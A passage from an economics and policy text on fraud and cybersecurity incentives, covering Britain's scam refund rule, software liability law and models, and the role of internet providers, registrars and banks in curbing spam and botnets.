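Losses from scams that sent consumers' money abroad changed little for several years, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The timing suggests that criminals were moving to payments the rule doesn't cover, and most of the people the evaluators interviewed thought so too. But the rule may not have caused the whole rise. With the £18 million included, the net benefit is negative only if the rule caused at least 90% of the rise and the costs were near the top of their range. Without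 the £18 million, displacement of between 44% and 74% of the rise would be enough to cancel the net benefit.

Scams involving cryptocurrency exchanges grew even more, from roughly £59 million to £153 million. They were already growing before the rule and fell slightly in value after it began. Most firms had included them in the fraud figures, so subtracting the whole increase would count much of it twice.

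The result also depends on how much fraud there would have been without the rule. The evaluators assumed that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level, which they considered cautious because online payments and criminals' use of AI were both growing. If fraud would otherwise have risen by 10%, the rule prevented about £35 million more than the table shows. If the name check and other measures would have cut fraud by 10% anyway, the rule prevented about £38 million, less than it cost.

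The evaluators did not count the cost of the time customers lose when a bank delays a legitimate payment. The regulator had earlier estimated this at £6–25 million a year, enough to cancel most or all of the net benefit. The evaluators also left out victims' distress. They estimated that there were 34,800 fewer scams a year, so if avoiding one is worth £500 to a victim beyond the money, that adds about £17 million a year to the benefits. The rule may well be worth having, but its financial benefits are too close to its costs to show that Britain had been tolerating far too much fraud.

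### Why two counts of the same fraud disagree

A few weeks before the evaluation appeared, UK Finance reported that APP losses had risen 19% in 2025, from £484.0 million to £576.4 million. Its figures include businesses and payments abroad, but losses on the consumer transfers that the evaluation covered rose 20%.

Much of the conflict arises because UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closed the case, while the evaluators used the date of the payment. If someone sends £20,000 to a fake investment fund in March 2024 and discovers the fraud in September 2025, UK Finance counts the loss in 2025, although the payment came before the refund rule. Victims of investment scams take about 18 months on average to report them, according to a claims company that handled 594 cases. Some of the rise in 2025 therefore reflects scams from 2023 and 2024.

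Counting by payment date has the opposite fault, because the most recent months always look too good. Someone who paid the same fund in June 2025 might not have noticed the scam by December, when the evaluators collected their data. To treat every month alike, the evaluators counted only scams that victims reported within six months of paying, which captured 80% of the reported losses from 2023. But this leaves out most slow scams both before and after the rule, so it can't show whether those rose or fell. UK Finance (2026) made this objection on the day the evaluation came out.

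The missing scams matter because investment scams made up 38% of all APP losses in 2025. Victims must claim within 13 months of a payment, so banks escape the cost of many scams that take 18 months to come to light. This casts doubt on the evaluators' assumption that the missing scams had fallen along with the rest because they are large and banks would want to avoid refunding them.

Delay doesn't explain the whole disagreement either. When Frontier Economics sorted its data by claim date, losses in the second half of 2025 were 20% higher than two years earlier. That figure is probably too high, because the data stopped in September and the evaluators assumed the summer's high rate continued for the last three months. But UK Finance's figures, which didn't rely on that assumption, show a 21% rise over the same period even without investment scams. Most victims of other scams discover the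 fraud much sooner, for example when a parcel never arrives.

Fraud may therefore have fallen when the rule arrived and then started to rise again. The rising number of fraudulent payments in mid-2025 fits this pattern. APP losses also rose in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Later rises are harder to attribute to scams that began before October 2024. Fraud probably did fall in the first year, but it is not yet clear that the fall will last.

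### Did customers become careless?

Some British payment firms worried that compulsory refunds would create moral hazard among customers. One told the evaluators that people buying expensive trainers on Facebook Marketplace would no longer bother with checks.

The evaluators found no evidence of a general change, but their tests were weak. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims, by value, for lack of care. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports the same share of claims for the rule's first 18 months, and 2% for the first quarter of 2026. There are no earlier figures for comparison, and banks say the standard is hard to apply. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for this reason while others rejected none, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the bank.

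Repeat claims are more informative, because people who have already received a refund know that refunds exist. The share of claims that came from repeat claimants was already rising before the rule, and it rose no faster afterwards. In a survey, 53% of people who had received a refund were confident of being refunded in future, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims. Even if they are right, they might still be careful, because a scam also takes up their time and causes distress.

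One reason to doubt that people became much more careless is that few knew about the rule. Only 24% had heard of it in January 2025, and about half of victims hadn't tried to get their money back. Carelessness could still grow as more people learn about the rule. It would most likely show up in fake sales, where the average loss was £671 in 2025 and a victim with a valid claim loses at most £100 of that. Payments to fake sellers have risen by more than 10% since the rule began, but so has online shopping.

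Some customers may also invent scams. Suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but their value rose only from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. A few firms accounted for the whole increase, and banks confirmed far fewer false claims than were suspected.

The first year's evidence suggests that making banks more careful mattered more than any loss of care among customers.

### Online platforms and phone companies

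Banks object that the rule makes them pay for scams that start elsewhere. UK Finance traced 66% of APP cases in 2025 to online sources, but these accounted for only 32% of the money lost because many were fake sales involving small sums. Phone calls and texts accounted for 17% of cases and 28% of losses. The figures rely on victims' reports, and the origin of almost a quarter of the losses is unknown.

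The kinds of fraud that are growing give some support to the banks' argument for sharing the bill, though the banks have an obvious interest in making it. When a criminal impersonates a bank or a supplier, the victim's bank can often spot that something is wrong. At one bank, new detection rules and an app notice showing whether the bank was really on the phone to the customer cut reports of such impersonation by more than 70%. Across all banks, scams that divert a payment from its intended recipient have fallen from over half of APP losses in 2020 to under a quarter.

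Banks find it harder to recognise scams involving fake sellers, investments and romances, because the victim is paying the person they mean to pay. Losses from these scams rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million. One firm described prevention of small, one-off purchase scams as "almost non-existent", because an alert for every such payment would overwhelm its staff and annoy honest customers. The refund rule protects victims of these scams and gives banks an incentive to prevent them, but banks mostly can't.

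A marketplace could instead verify its sellers, and a social network could check who is paying for an investment advert. UK Finance reports that sharing intelligence with one major platform raised its detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. If platforms can remove a fake seller more cheaply than banks can stop each of the seller's victims from paying, platforms are the least-cost avoiders. Under Britain's refund rule, they owe victims' banks nothing. UK Finance wants the law to require seller checks and financial contributions from technology and telecoms firms, and the regulator has also called for a "step-change" from these firms.

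Simply adding platforms to the list of payers would divide the incentive to prevent fraud among more firms. If three firms each bore a third of a £100 scam, none would pay £40 for a check that would stop it. Varian's solution, a standard of care, avoids this because a firm that fails to meet it can be held liable for the whole loss.

Some other jurisdictions have moved in that direction. Since December 2024, Singapore has required banks and phone companies to take specific steps against certain phishing scams. A bank that fails in its duties bears the loss. If the bank has met its duties but the phone company has not, the phone company pays. Australia passed a law in February 2025 that allows its government to impose duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Companies that breach these duties face large fines, and victims can seek compensation. European Union negotiators agreed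 in November 2025 that platforms should repay payment firms for refunds if the platforms knew about fraudulent content and left it up.

Under these schemes, unlike Britain's, a firm that has done what the law requires owes nothing, so it has little reason to look for better ways to stop scams. In Singapore, the customer bears the loss if the bank and the phone company have both met their duties.

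## Whether software makers should pay for insecure products

Britain's refund rule overrides banks' own terms, but software makers have mostly been free to write terms that leave losses with their customers. The licence that people click through before installing a program typically promises very little about how well it works, and limits any compensation to the program's price. The US government complained in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy that makers can use their market position to "fully disclaim liability by contract" (quoted in Uren, 2024, *The EU Throws a Hand Grenade on Software Liability*).

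American courts have usually enforced these terms. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington state ruled against M.A. Mortenson, a construction company that had submitted a bid $1.95 million too low because of a bug in software it had bought. The vendor had already found the bug and sent a corrected version to some other customers, but its licence limited its liability to the price of the software, and the court upheld the limit.

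People who never agreed to a licence, such as patients whose records leak from a hospital's server, face other obstacles to suing the software's maker. American courts generally don't award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. The patients would also have to show that the flaw caused their loss, which is hard when a criminal chose to exploit it and the hospital may not have installed a patch. The Washington Legal Foundation (2004) denied that developers were in a "liability-free zone", and the lawyer Scher (2013), in *Setting the Stage for a Software Liability Discussion*, stressed that the rules vary by jurisdiction and market.

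### The case for making the vendor pay

Suppose 10,000 businesses use a program with a flaw that the vendor could have removed before release for $200,000. If each business spends three hours installing the patch, at $50 an hour, patching costs $1.5 million in all, and businesses that patch late may still lose data. The vendor is the least-cost avoider, meaning it can prevent the harm for the least money, but its licence leaves it with little reason to act. eWeek's *Security* made this argument for putting most of the burden on vendors.

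Liability would also help with the problem that buyers can't judge security. If a careless vendor expects to pay $40 per customer in claims and a careful one expects to pay $5, the careful vendor has a $35 price advantage, even if customers can't tell the two products apart.

Schneier, in *Information Security and Externalities*, argued that liability would make chief executives care about fixing flaws because it would affect their balance sheets. He didn't want vendors to pay for everything, since attackers and the owners of badly run networks are also responsible, but he objected to network owners bearing the whole cost.

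### The objections

A vendor that pays for every loss doesn't have to write bug-free code, which is impossible according to the most common objection to liability. As in the Gordon–Loeb model, it can fix the flaws that cost less to fix than to leave, and pay for the harm from the rest. Lawfare's *Bad Code* argues that the difficulty of writing good code strengthens the case for liability. One reason to agree is that customers, who usually can't see the code, are even worse placed to find its flaws. They would pay for the remaining losses through higher prices, much as they pay for insurance.

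A better objection is that customers also have to take care. Many are already slow to install patches, and they would have even less reason to hurry if vendors refunded every loss. Courts can reduce the compensation of a customer who ignored a patch, but they would have to decide how quickly, for example, a hospital that must test each patch should install it. According to The New Republic, the security expert Daniel Geer went further and thought users should bear the costs of the insecure code they use.

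Much software also comes from volunteers who give it away. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) notes that the vendor of the server software it studied is a group of volunteers and a non-profit foundation, so making the vendor pay for patching is impossible. Volunteers who faced lawsuits would probably stop publishing their code. A law can instead make companies responsible for the free code they build into products they sell.

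A start-up can't lose more than it has, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent very large losses. Yet the threat of bankruptcy might still keep founders out of the market, leaving it to large vendors that can afford a lawsuit.

Finally, holding software makers liable requires a way to establish blame. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), which surveys 123 articles, found little sign of consensus on whether a claim should rest on the vendor's carelessness (negligence) or on a defect in the product, regardless of who was careless. A negligence claim requires courts to decide what careful development looks like, while a defect claim requires them to decide how secure a product should be.

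### When full liability backfires

Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, shows why a vendor that pays for all its customers' losses may still spend its money badly. In the model, the vendor chooses how much to spend on preventing attacks and how much on finding bugs before attackers do. The vendor can announce any bug it finds, and expert customers then choose whether to protect themselves, which costs them time and money. Other customers do nothing. The law makes the vendor pay some share of customers' losses, but not the cost of their precautions.

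Suppose a vendor could remove a flaw before release for $300,000, or find it afterwards and issue a patch for $100,000. Customers would spend another $400,000 installing the patch. If the vendor did neither, customers would lose $1 million. Removing the flaw early is better for society, because it costs $300,000 instead of $500,000. But a vendor liable for customers' losses and not for their patching costs will choose the patch, which costs it only $100,000. Lam finds that full liability leads to too little prevention and too much bug-hunting after release.

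A minimum standard could require the vendor to remove such flaws before release, but others would still turn up later. Suppose finding one of them would save customers $100,000 in losses but cost them $60,000 in patching, a net benefit to society of $40,000. A vendor that pays for all losses would gain $100,000 by finding the flaw, while one that pays for none would gain nothing unless the flaw would hurt its reputation. A vendor that pays 40% of the losses would gain $40,000, the same as society, so it has the right incentive. Lam therefore recommends combining a standard with partial liability. Full liability would work on its own if it also covered customers' precautions, but the time and effort customers spend on them are hard to measure.

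Lam leaves out prices. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) models a vendor that sets a price and customers who decide whether to buy the program and whether to install its patches. Customers who don't patch increase the risk for everyone else. No one can patch against a *zero-day* attack, which uses a flaw before the vendor has released a fix.

A simplified example shows how liability can backfire by raising the price. Suppose 100 large customers each value a program at $1,000 a year and 100 small ones each value it at $500. Zero-day attacks cost each small customer an average of $50 a year and each large one $400. If the small customers stopped using the program, attacks would spread less and cost each large customer only $200.

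| Per year | Customers bear their losses | Vendor pays for all losses |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable price | $450 | $1,000 |
| Who buys | All 200 customers | The 100 large ones |
| Losses from attacks | $45,000 | $20,000 |
| Vendor's profit | $90,000 | $80,000 |
| Net benefit to vendor and customers together | $105,000 | $80,000 |

Once the vendor has to pay for losses, it earns more by pricing out small customers than by covering the losses from the extra attacks they make possible. Losses fall by more than half, but the vendor and its customers are $25,000 worse off overall. August's summary of the research, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, concludes that making vendors pay for losses mostly reduces welfare, even when it makes them spend more on security. In another model, *The effect of liability and patch release on software security* (2011), differences in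 customers' losses are a key factor in how well liability works.

August and Tunca compared liability for losses with two alternatives, a minimum level of security spending and making the vendor pay for customers' patching. When zero-day attacks are rare enough, liability for losses can improve both security and welfare, but a minimum standard can do better. When zero-day attacks are common and patching is fairly cheap, the best policy makes the vendor pay part of the patching costs, for example through a discount for customers who agree to patch promptly. If patching is expensive, sharing the costs doesn't work either. These results are theoretical, and applying them to a real market would require good estimates of how often zero-day attacks happen and what patching costs.

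### Europe's two laws

The European Union has adopted both a standard and liability, in separate laws. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets the standard for most hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. Some products with their own rules, such as cars and medical devices, are exempt. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design products to meet security requirements, check third-party components, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

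The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also tell affected users. Reporting a flaw does not in itself increase the manufacturer's liability. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty covers products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, but doesn't require manufacturers to search old products for flaws. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) predicts that the duty will put more pressure on companies to fix flaws, because disclosure was mostly voluntary before.

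The Act mostly spares volunteers. It covers free and open-source software only if the supplier makes money from it, and puts lighter duties on foundations that support such software for commercial use. A company that uses a free component in its own product must check it, fix any flaw it finds, and where applicable give the fix to its maintainers, so the cost falls on a firm with revenue.

The second law, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), lets victims claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the new directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline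 for member states to write it into national law. The old rules will still cover earlier products.

The directive addresses several of the objections. Manufacturers can't exclude liability to victims by contract, and their liability isn't reduced because a hacker exploited the flaw. They can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update, but a court may cut the compensation of someone who carelessly failed to install one. A small software firm can sign a contract that stops a larger manufacturer using its code from reclaiming damages from it. To make defects easier to prove, courts must presume one if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence or the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. When a case is too technical for the victim to prove, showing that a defect is likely can be enough. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

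A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Uren describes this as the highest possible bar. A vendor could hardly meet it for a familiar flaw such as SQL injection, however much it had spent on testing. But a bug makes a product defective only if the product is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

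The directive is much narrower in the losses it covers.

| What happens | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A hacked heater starts a fire in someone's home | Yes |
| Malicious software destroys a family's photos | Yes, for the cost of recovering them, unless a free backup exists |
| Ransomware destroys a company's files | No |
| Thieves copy a patient's medical records | No, though data-protection law may help |
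| Thieves use a flaw to empty someone's savings account | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The directive therefore gives makers of connected home devices a stronger reason to improve security than makers of business software, even though a single flaw in business software can expose millions of people's records. Most of the new pressure on business software makers will have to come from the Cyber Resilience Act and its fines.

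### The American proposal

The Biden administration's 2023 strategy proposed a law that would set standards for secure development and stop vendors from disclaiming all liability. By October 2024 the proposal had made little progress, which Uren attributed to a lack of political will, heavy lobbying and disagreement about how liability should work. No such law had passed when the administration left office in January 2025. A February 2026 post on Energy Central, an energy industry website, still discussed whether a law or a regulation could work.

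Jim Dempsey of Stanford has suggested a way around the disagreement, described in Livesay (2024), *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*. Regulators would set a "floor" based on common flaws that attackers routinely exploit, and vendors that followed technical standards for secure development would qualify for a "safe harbor" from liability. The plan is similar to Lam's combination of a standard and partial liability, and it would spare courts from deciding from scratch how much testing was enough. But it might also encourage vendors to do only what the standard requires, like the firms that stop at three stars in the model of Japan's ratings.

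### What would show that the laws work

There is no evidence yet on whether either European law improves security. The Act's main duties take effect in a year, and no court can have decided a case under the new directive.

If insecurity is mainly a matter of incentives, the Act should first reduce the flaws that vendors already know how to prevent, such as default passwords, and updates should arrive sooner. If the main obstacle is technical, even heavy fines should do little about subtler flaws. Researchers could compare products that the Act covers with exempt ones, such as free software that nobody sells, though the two differ in many other ways. Comparing products sold in Europe with those sold in America would probably be less useful, because many vendors ship the same code everywhere and American products would also improve if the Act worked.

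The simplest measures could be misleading. Reports of exploited flaws will probably rise because reporting has only just become compulsory, and there is no earlier count to compare them with. A lack of court judgments could mean that products are safe or that few people will sue over lost photographs. Losses could fall because vendors raised their prices or withdrew products from Europe, just as the vendor in the earlier example dropped its small customers. An evaluation would need to track prices, withdrawals and the number of small vendors as well as attacks.

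ENISA must deliver its first report on trends in the notifications by September 2028. Member states must publish appeal-court judgments under the directive. By December 2030, the European Commission must evaluate the directive's costs and benefits, including whether manufacturers can buy insurance against claims.

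## Internet providers, domain registrars and payment processors as points of control

Laws like Europe's may make future products safer, but they do little about insecure devices already in use or the criminals who exploit them. Criminals depend on ordinary companies. An infected camera reaches the internet through its owner's internet provider, and a website that sells fake pills needs a domain name from a registrar and a bank to collect card payments. These companies neither commit the crime nor suffer much from it, but one of them may still be able to prevent it at the lowest cost, as Britain's refund rule assumes of the banks that receive stolen money.

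Suppose a seller of fake pills sends a billion emails. Thousands of email services have to filter them, and arresting the seller may require police in several countries to cooperate. The bank that handles the seller's card payments can see the money arriving and can end its contract with the seller, so it could stop the business by closing one account. But that achieves little if the seller can open another account the next morning, so how well this approach works depends largely on how hard the intermediary is to replace.

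### Making network operators pay

Varian (2000) argued in *Managing Online Security Risks* that universities, as well as home broadband companies, should bear some of the cost of attacks that leave their networks. The attackers of early 2000 had used computers on poorly protected university networks. This was a nuisance for the universities, but Yahoo, one of the targets, bore most of the cost. Making the universities pay for some of the damage would give them a stronger reason to secure their networks. Varian thought it pointless to charge home users, because the average user was "essentially clueless" about how to stop attackers from taking over their computer.

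The law already holds some bystanders liable for harm caused by others. Lichtman, in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, gives the example of landlords, who sometimes have to pay when they take too few precautions against crimes that harm their tenants.

An operator that must pay for the damage from every attack might cut off too many customers, however. Suppose it receives a warning that a customer's machine is infected, and the warning has only a 10% chance of being right. Leaving an infected machine connected will do $100 of damage. Cutting the customer off costs the operator $5, and a customer cut off by mistake loses $30. The operator will cut the customer off, because spending $5 saves it $10 on average. But customers lose an average of $27 per warning from mistaken disconnections, so the decision costs $32 in all to prevent $10 of damage. If the operator had to compensate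 people it cut off by mistake, it would ignore this warning and still act on one with a 50% chance of being right.

In 2008 Ross Anderson and others proposed fixed penalties for internet providers that respond slowly to requests to remove infected machines. A fixed penalty is easier for a court to apply than one based on how much damage each machine did.

### Which providers have the infected machines

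Whether providers are a practical place to act depends on where the infected machines are. Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used. From 2005 to 2008 it received 63 billion spam messages from about 138 million internet addresses. Botnets sent roughly 80% to 90% of all spam in those years, so most of these internet addresses probably belonged to infected machines. The researchers identified which of them belonged to 200 providers that held most of the market in 40 countries.

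Ten providers accounted for about 30% of the addresses worldwide, and 50 accounted for more than half. The next 150 added only eight percentage points. Although there were somewhere between 4,000 and 100,000 internet providers in the world, a government campaign that reached 50 well-known companies could cover much of the problem.

Providers of similar size typically differed about a hundredfold in their number of infected machines, and at least tenfold within the United States and Germany. Such gaps are hard to explain technically, because providers in one country deal with the same software and the same criminals. Some of the gap may come from the measurements, though. A provider that often changes its customers' internet addresses will seem to have more infected machines than it does, and one that stops customers' computers from sending email directly will seem to have fewer. Van Eeten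 and colleagues found the same pattern when they used daily counts and the volume of spam, which deals with much of the first problem but not all of the second.

Incentives explain why internet providers do little about infected customers better than they explain the differences between providers. One provider with more than four million customers told researchers that it contacted about 1,000 infected customers a month. If only 1% of its customers were infected, contacting all 40,000 once would take over three years at that rate. Helping these customers is expensive and mostly benefits strangers, and people choosing a provider can't tell which ones do it. Providers do have some incentive to act, because customers call to complain when other networks refuse their email.

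Large providers had slightly fewer infected machines per customer than small ones, perhaps because they automate more of the work. Moore, Clayton and Anderson had predicted that very large providers would do worse, because other networks can't practically refuse their email. Providers that earned more per customer did no better than others. So managers facing much the same incentives seem to have made quite different choices.

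### Cutting off infected customers

A few years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology and in Japan tested what a provider can achieve (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019, *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*). They worked with a medium-sized European provider whose customers had cameras, routers and other devices infected with Mirai. The provider quarantined some of these customers in what the industry calls a "walled garden". They could reach only 41 approved websites, including online banking, webmail and sites with clean-up tools. When they tried to open any other page, they saw a notice about the infection and instructions for removing it.

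Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 newly infected customers to three groups. They tracked infections with decoy devices, sensors on unused internet addresses that pick up Mirai's attempts to spread, and a non-profit group's list of infected addresses. They counted customers as still infected if they reappeared in the data during the three weeks after the 14-day test.

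| | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed the same advice | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Not contacted for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The emails had no measurable effect. Quarantine worked, but because the figure in the last row is so high, the provider had to quarantine five or six customers for each extra one that was clean after two weeks. Mirai disappears when a device restarts, which helps explain why so many infections ended on their own. About 37% of infections in the group left alone vanished within an hour.

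Restarting a device leaves it as vulnerable as before, and in the researchers' laboratory Mirai reinfected such devices within minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined at an earlier stage, only five had another infection in the following five months. Nobody has a good explanation for this low rate. Many customers misunderstood the problem and ran antivirus software on their PCs, which has no effect on an infected camera.

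Quarantine also seems to work before a device is infected. *Tell me you fixed it* studied 1,688 customers whose devices attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. It found that 87% of the quarantined customers fixed the problem, even though they could release themselves without doing so.

Despite these results, the provider in the Mirai experiment quarantined only customers of its main consumer brand, not business customers or customers of its cheaper brand. It also acted only on the non-profit's list, which on a typical day showed about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' own sensors detected. Çetin and colleagues expected weak incentives to keep quarantine from spreading. It would be interesting to repeat the experiment at a provider that had to pay for the infections it left alone.

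A household disconnected by mistake may lose a day's work, so customers need an easy way to end a quarantine. In the experiment, customers could release themselves by filling in a form saying what they had done. After two more quarantines within 30 days, they had to ask the provider's staff instead. Quarantines ended after 30 days regardless. M3AAWG's *Use of a Walled Garden*, guidance from an industry group that fights online abuse, requires providers to explain how to get out. However, Shostack's *The Worst User Experience In Computer Security?* describes cleaning an infected computer while visiting family and still seeing warnings from the American provider Xfinity that it was infected.

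### Taking away website names

A registrar can suspend a website's domain name, so that links to it stop working wherever the site is hosted. It can also make names harder to get. In December 2009 the organisation that manages China's .cn names began requiring identity documents from buyers. In 2011 He Liu and colleagues compared spam and registration records before and after the change, and found that spammers had largely given up .cn names but moved to other endings, especially Russia's .ru.

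Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), studied spam from August to October 2010, when the Chinese rule was nearly a year old. NauNet, a Russian registrar, had registered almost 40% of the domain names advertised in the spam. The next three largest registrars were Chinese, since Chinese registrars also sell names with other endings. NauNet could have disrupted a lot of spam for a while by suspending its spammers' names. But spammers could choose from roughly 900 accredited registrars, and a new name could cost less than a dollar in bulk. The researchers concluded that spammers were too agile for such measures to do much lasting good.

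Registrars also have little reason to look into complaints. If an employee paid $20 an hour spends 15 minutes checking one, that costs $5, several times what the registrar charged for the name.

Since April 2024, ICANN, the non-profit body that accredits registrars, has contractually required them to act promptly when they have evidence that a customer is using a name for phishing, malicious software or a botnet. Spam counts only if it helps to deliver one of these, so the rule doesn't cover a shop that advertises fake watches by email. It also doesn't cover national endings like .cn and .ru, because ICANN's contracts don't apply to them. The rule should make careless registrars less attractive to phishers, but spammers could escape it much as they escaped the Chinese rule.

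Suspending domain names can also hurt innocent owners. About one in eight of the spam links that Levchenko and colleagues followed seemed to pass through a page planted on a hacked website. If the site belonged to a bakery, suspending its domain name would take down the bakery's own pages and email, when deleting the planted page would be enough. ICANN's rule therefore lets registrars choose a response that takes such side effects into account.

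### Following a spam email to the bank

Levchenko and colleagues traced the whole spam business to find which part would be hardest to replace. They began with nearly a billion links from spam emails, some from anti-spam companies and other partners and the rest from computers that the researchers had deliberately let botnets take over. Their software visited the sites behind the links and recorded who had registered each domain name and where the servers were. Many links led to the same sites, so the software could cover more than 98% of the links by visiting far fewer of them.

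The researchers then grouped sites that looked alike and kept those selling medicines and herbal products, fake luxury goods or pirated software. More than a third of the links led to these shops, which used 69,002 domain names but belonged to 45 sales programmes. The spammers were mostly advertisers who typically earned a commission of 30% to 50% on each sale, while the programmes took the payments and arranged delivery.

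Finally, the researchers attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. Banks authorised 76 of them and completed 56, and 49 orders arrived. The company that issued the cards could tell the researchers which bank received each payment on the seller's behalf.

One order began with an email advertising Viagra, sent by a botnet. The link in the email used a domain name from a Russian registrar and led, through a server in China, to a website in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the pills came from India ten days later.

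Press accounts of the study give different numbers of banks. The 76 authorised purchases went through 13 banks, but three of these, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam. That is a share of the advertising, not of sales, which the researchers couldn't see. To calculate it, they assumed that every site in a programme used the same bank, which their test purchases generally confirmed.

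Registrars were fairly concentrated too, but a bank is much harder to replace. Only Visa and Mastercard reached enough Western buyers, few banks would knowingly handle such sales, and a new account took days or weeks to open. The researchers kept buying for another four months, during which several programmes changed banks but only one new bank appeared.

"Click Trajectories" proposed that American banks refuse certain kinds of card payment to banks listed as serving spammers. A few test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could find new banks, and American banks already blocked some online gambling payments in this way. Persuading the sellers' banks directly would be slower, partly because the sales might not be illegal in those banks' countries.

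### What happened when the accounts closed

By 2011 companies were doing a version of this. A brand owner buys a fake from a website and sends the evidence to the card network, which identifies the seller's bank and tells it to act or face fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) spent two years following 40 programmes that sold medicines or pirated software, and made 429 successful purchases. They also learned when brand owners had filed about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the account in the complaint stopped taking payments within 30 days.

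The table shows what happened the next time the researchers bought from a programme that had stopped using an account.

| Next purchase | No complaint about the old account (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to find another bank. They put few out of business, at least by this measure, since test purchases stopped going through almost as often when nobody had complained. Some of these purchases may also have failed because sellers had learned to spot them.

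Sellers of pirated software did worse. Purchases stopped after six of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, compared with eight of the 44 that didn't. These numbers are small, but the sellers' messages are consistent with them. One programme told its spammers in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. Soon afterwards, a participant in a Russian-language forum reported that all such programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the closures to a large software company that had complained about every programme and then about each new account the programmes opened. Drug makers pursued their counterfeiters less thoroughly, in a bigger and more profitable market, and most of those sellers kept going.

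A seller can lose a lot of money when its account closes, even if it finds a new bank. Banks often hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, and keep it if they find evidence of crime. A programme that sells $2 million a month could therefore lose up to $1.2 million after a complaint based on a test purchase that might have cost $50.

Pirated software nearly disappeared from this market even though nobody had fixed any software, cleaned any infected computers or arrested the sellers. This fairly strongly supports the claim in the incentive account that some intermediaries could already act cheaply. But the change required a company with a strong motive to complain, and the banks acted because they faced fines.

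### How sellers evaded the checks

Sellers then tried to avoid test purchases. Some telephoned new customers to check they were genuine, and others demanded a copy of a driving licence or a prescription. Honest customers also disliked these checks, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Two programmes that sold software stopped selling the complaining company's products. The company then had no grounds to complain, so the programmes kept their accounts while still selling other companies' software illegally.

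Other sellers lied to the banks about what they sold. Card payments carry a code for the type of business. In 2010 close to 90% of the medicine purchases had the right code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% had a wrong one, such as the code for a grocery. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. These methods were riskier for the sellers, because a bank can close such an account as soon as it notices the deception, regardless of what the brand owner can prove.

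Counterfeiters also moved to banks that were harder to pressure. ZedCash, the programme behind most of the fake watches in the 2010 purchases, had used the bank in Saint Kitts, but by 2012 it was using the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China. In a later project, these two and the Bank of Communications handled the payments for 97% of 300 purchases of fake luxury goods, according to NYU Tandon's *Spam Trail Leads to China’s Three Largest Banks*.

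Having three banks handle nearly all the payments creates a useful point of control only if somebody can put pressure on those banks. Visa could threaten to expel a small Caribbean bank without losing much business. Threatening the largest Chinese banks was more awkward because, as Michigan Public (2016) reported, they gave Visa access to a huge market and most of their business was legitimate. Foreign courts had trouble too. A New York judge fined the Bank of China for refusing to name clients who sold fake handbags, and the bank appealed on privacy grounds. The Los Angeles Times (2015) blamed a lack of legal cooperation between China and the West for making such banks a shelter for counterfeiters.

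Specialist middlemen had also appeared. In *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy (2016) described "rogue payment facilitators" who sell card processing to counterfeiters and promise to keep it running despite complaints. McCoy and three co-authors later reported on 424 test purchases in "Bullet-Proof Payment Processing". The merchants quickly took evasive action once the purchases began, according to APWG, an anti-phishing group whose conference gave the paper an award. The approach may still raise counterfeiters' costs, since the middlemen presumably charge for the risk, but brand owners now have to keep paying to counter the evasion.

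Closing an account on a brand owner's complaint can also be unfair, because no court has to decide whether the seller broke the law. A lawful shop that resells genuine handbags could lose its account, and the money its bank was holding back, if a brand owner mistook its goods for fakes. McCoy and colleagues followed only sellers they had already identified as illicit, so their results don't show how often this happens. A right of appeal before the bank keeps the money would protect such shops without weakening enforcement much, since the account could stay closed during the appeal.

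### The cost of switching

The prices in the table come from Levchenko and colleagues and from McCoy and colleagues, and date from about 2009 to 2012.

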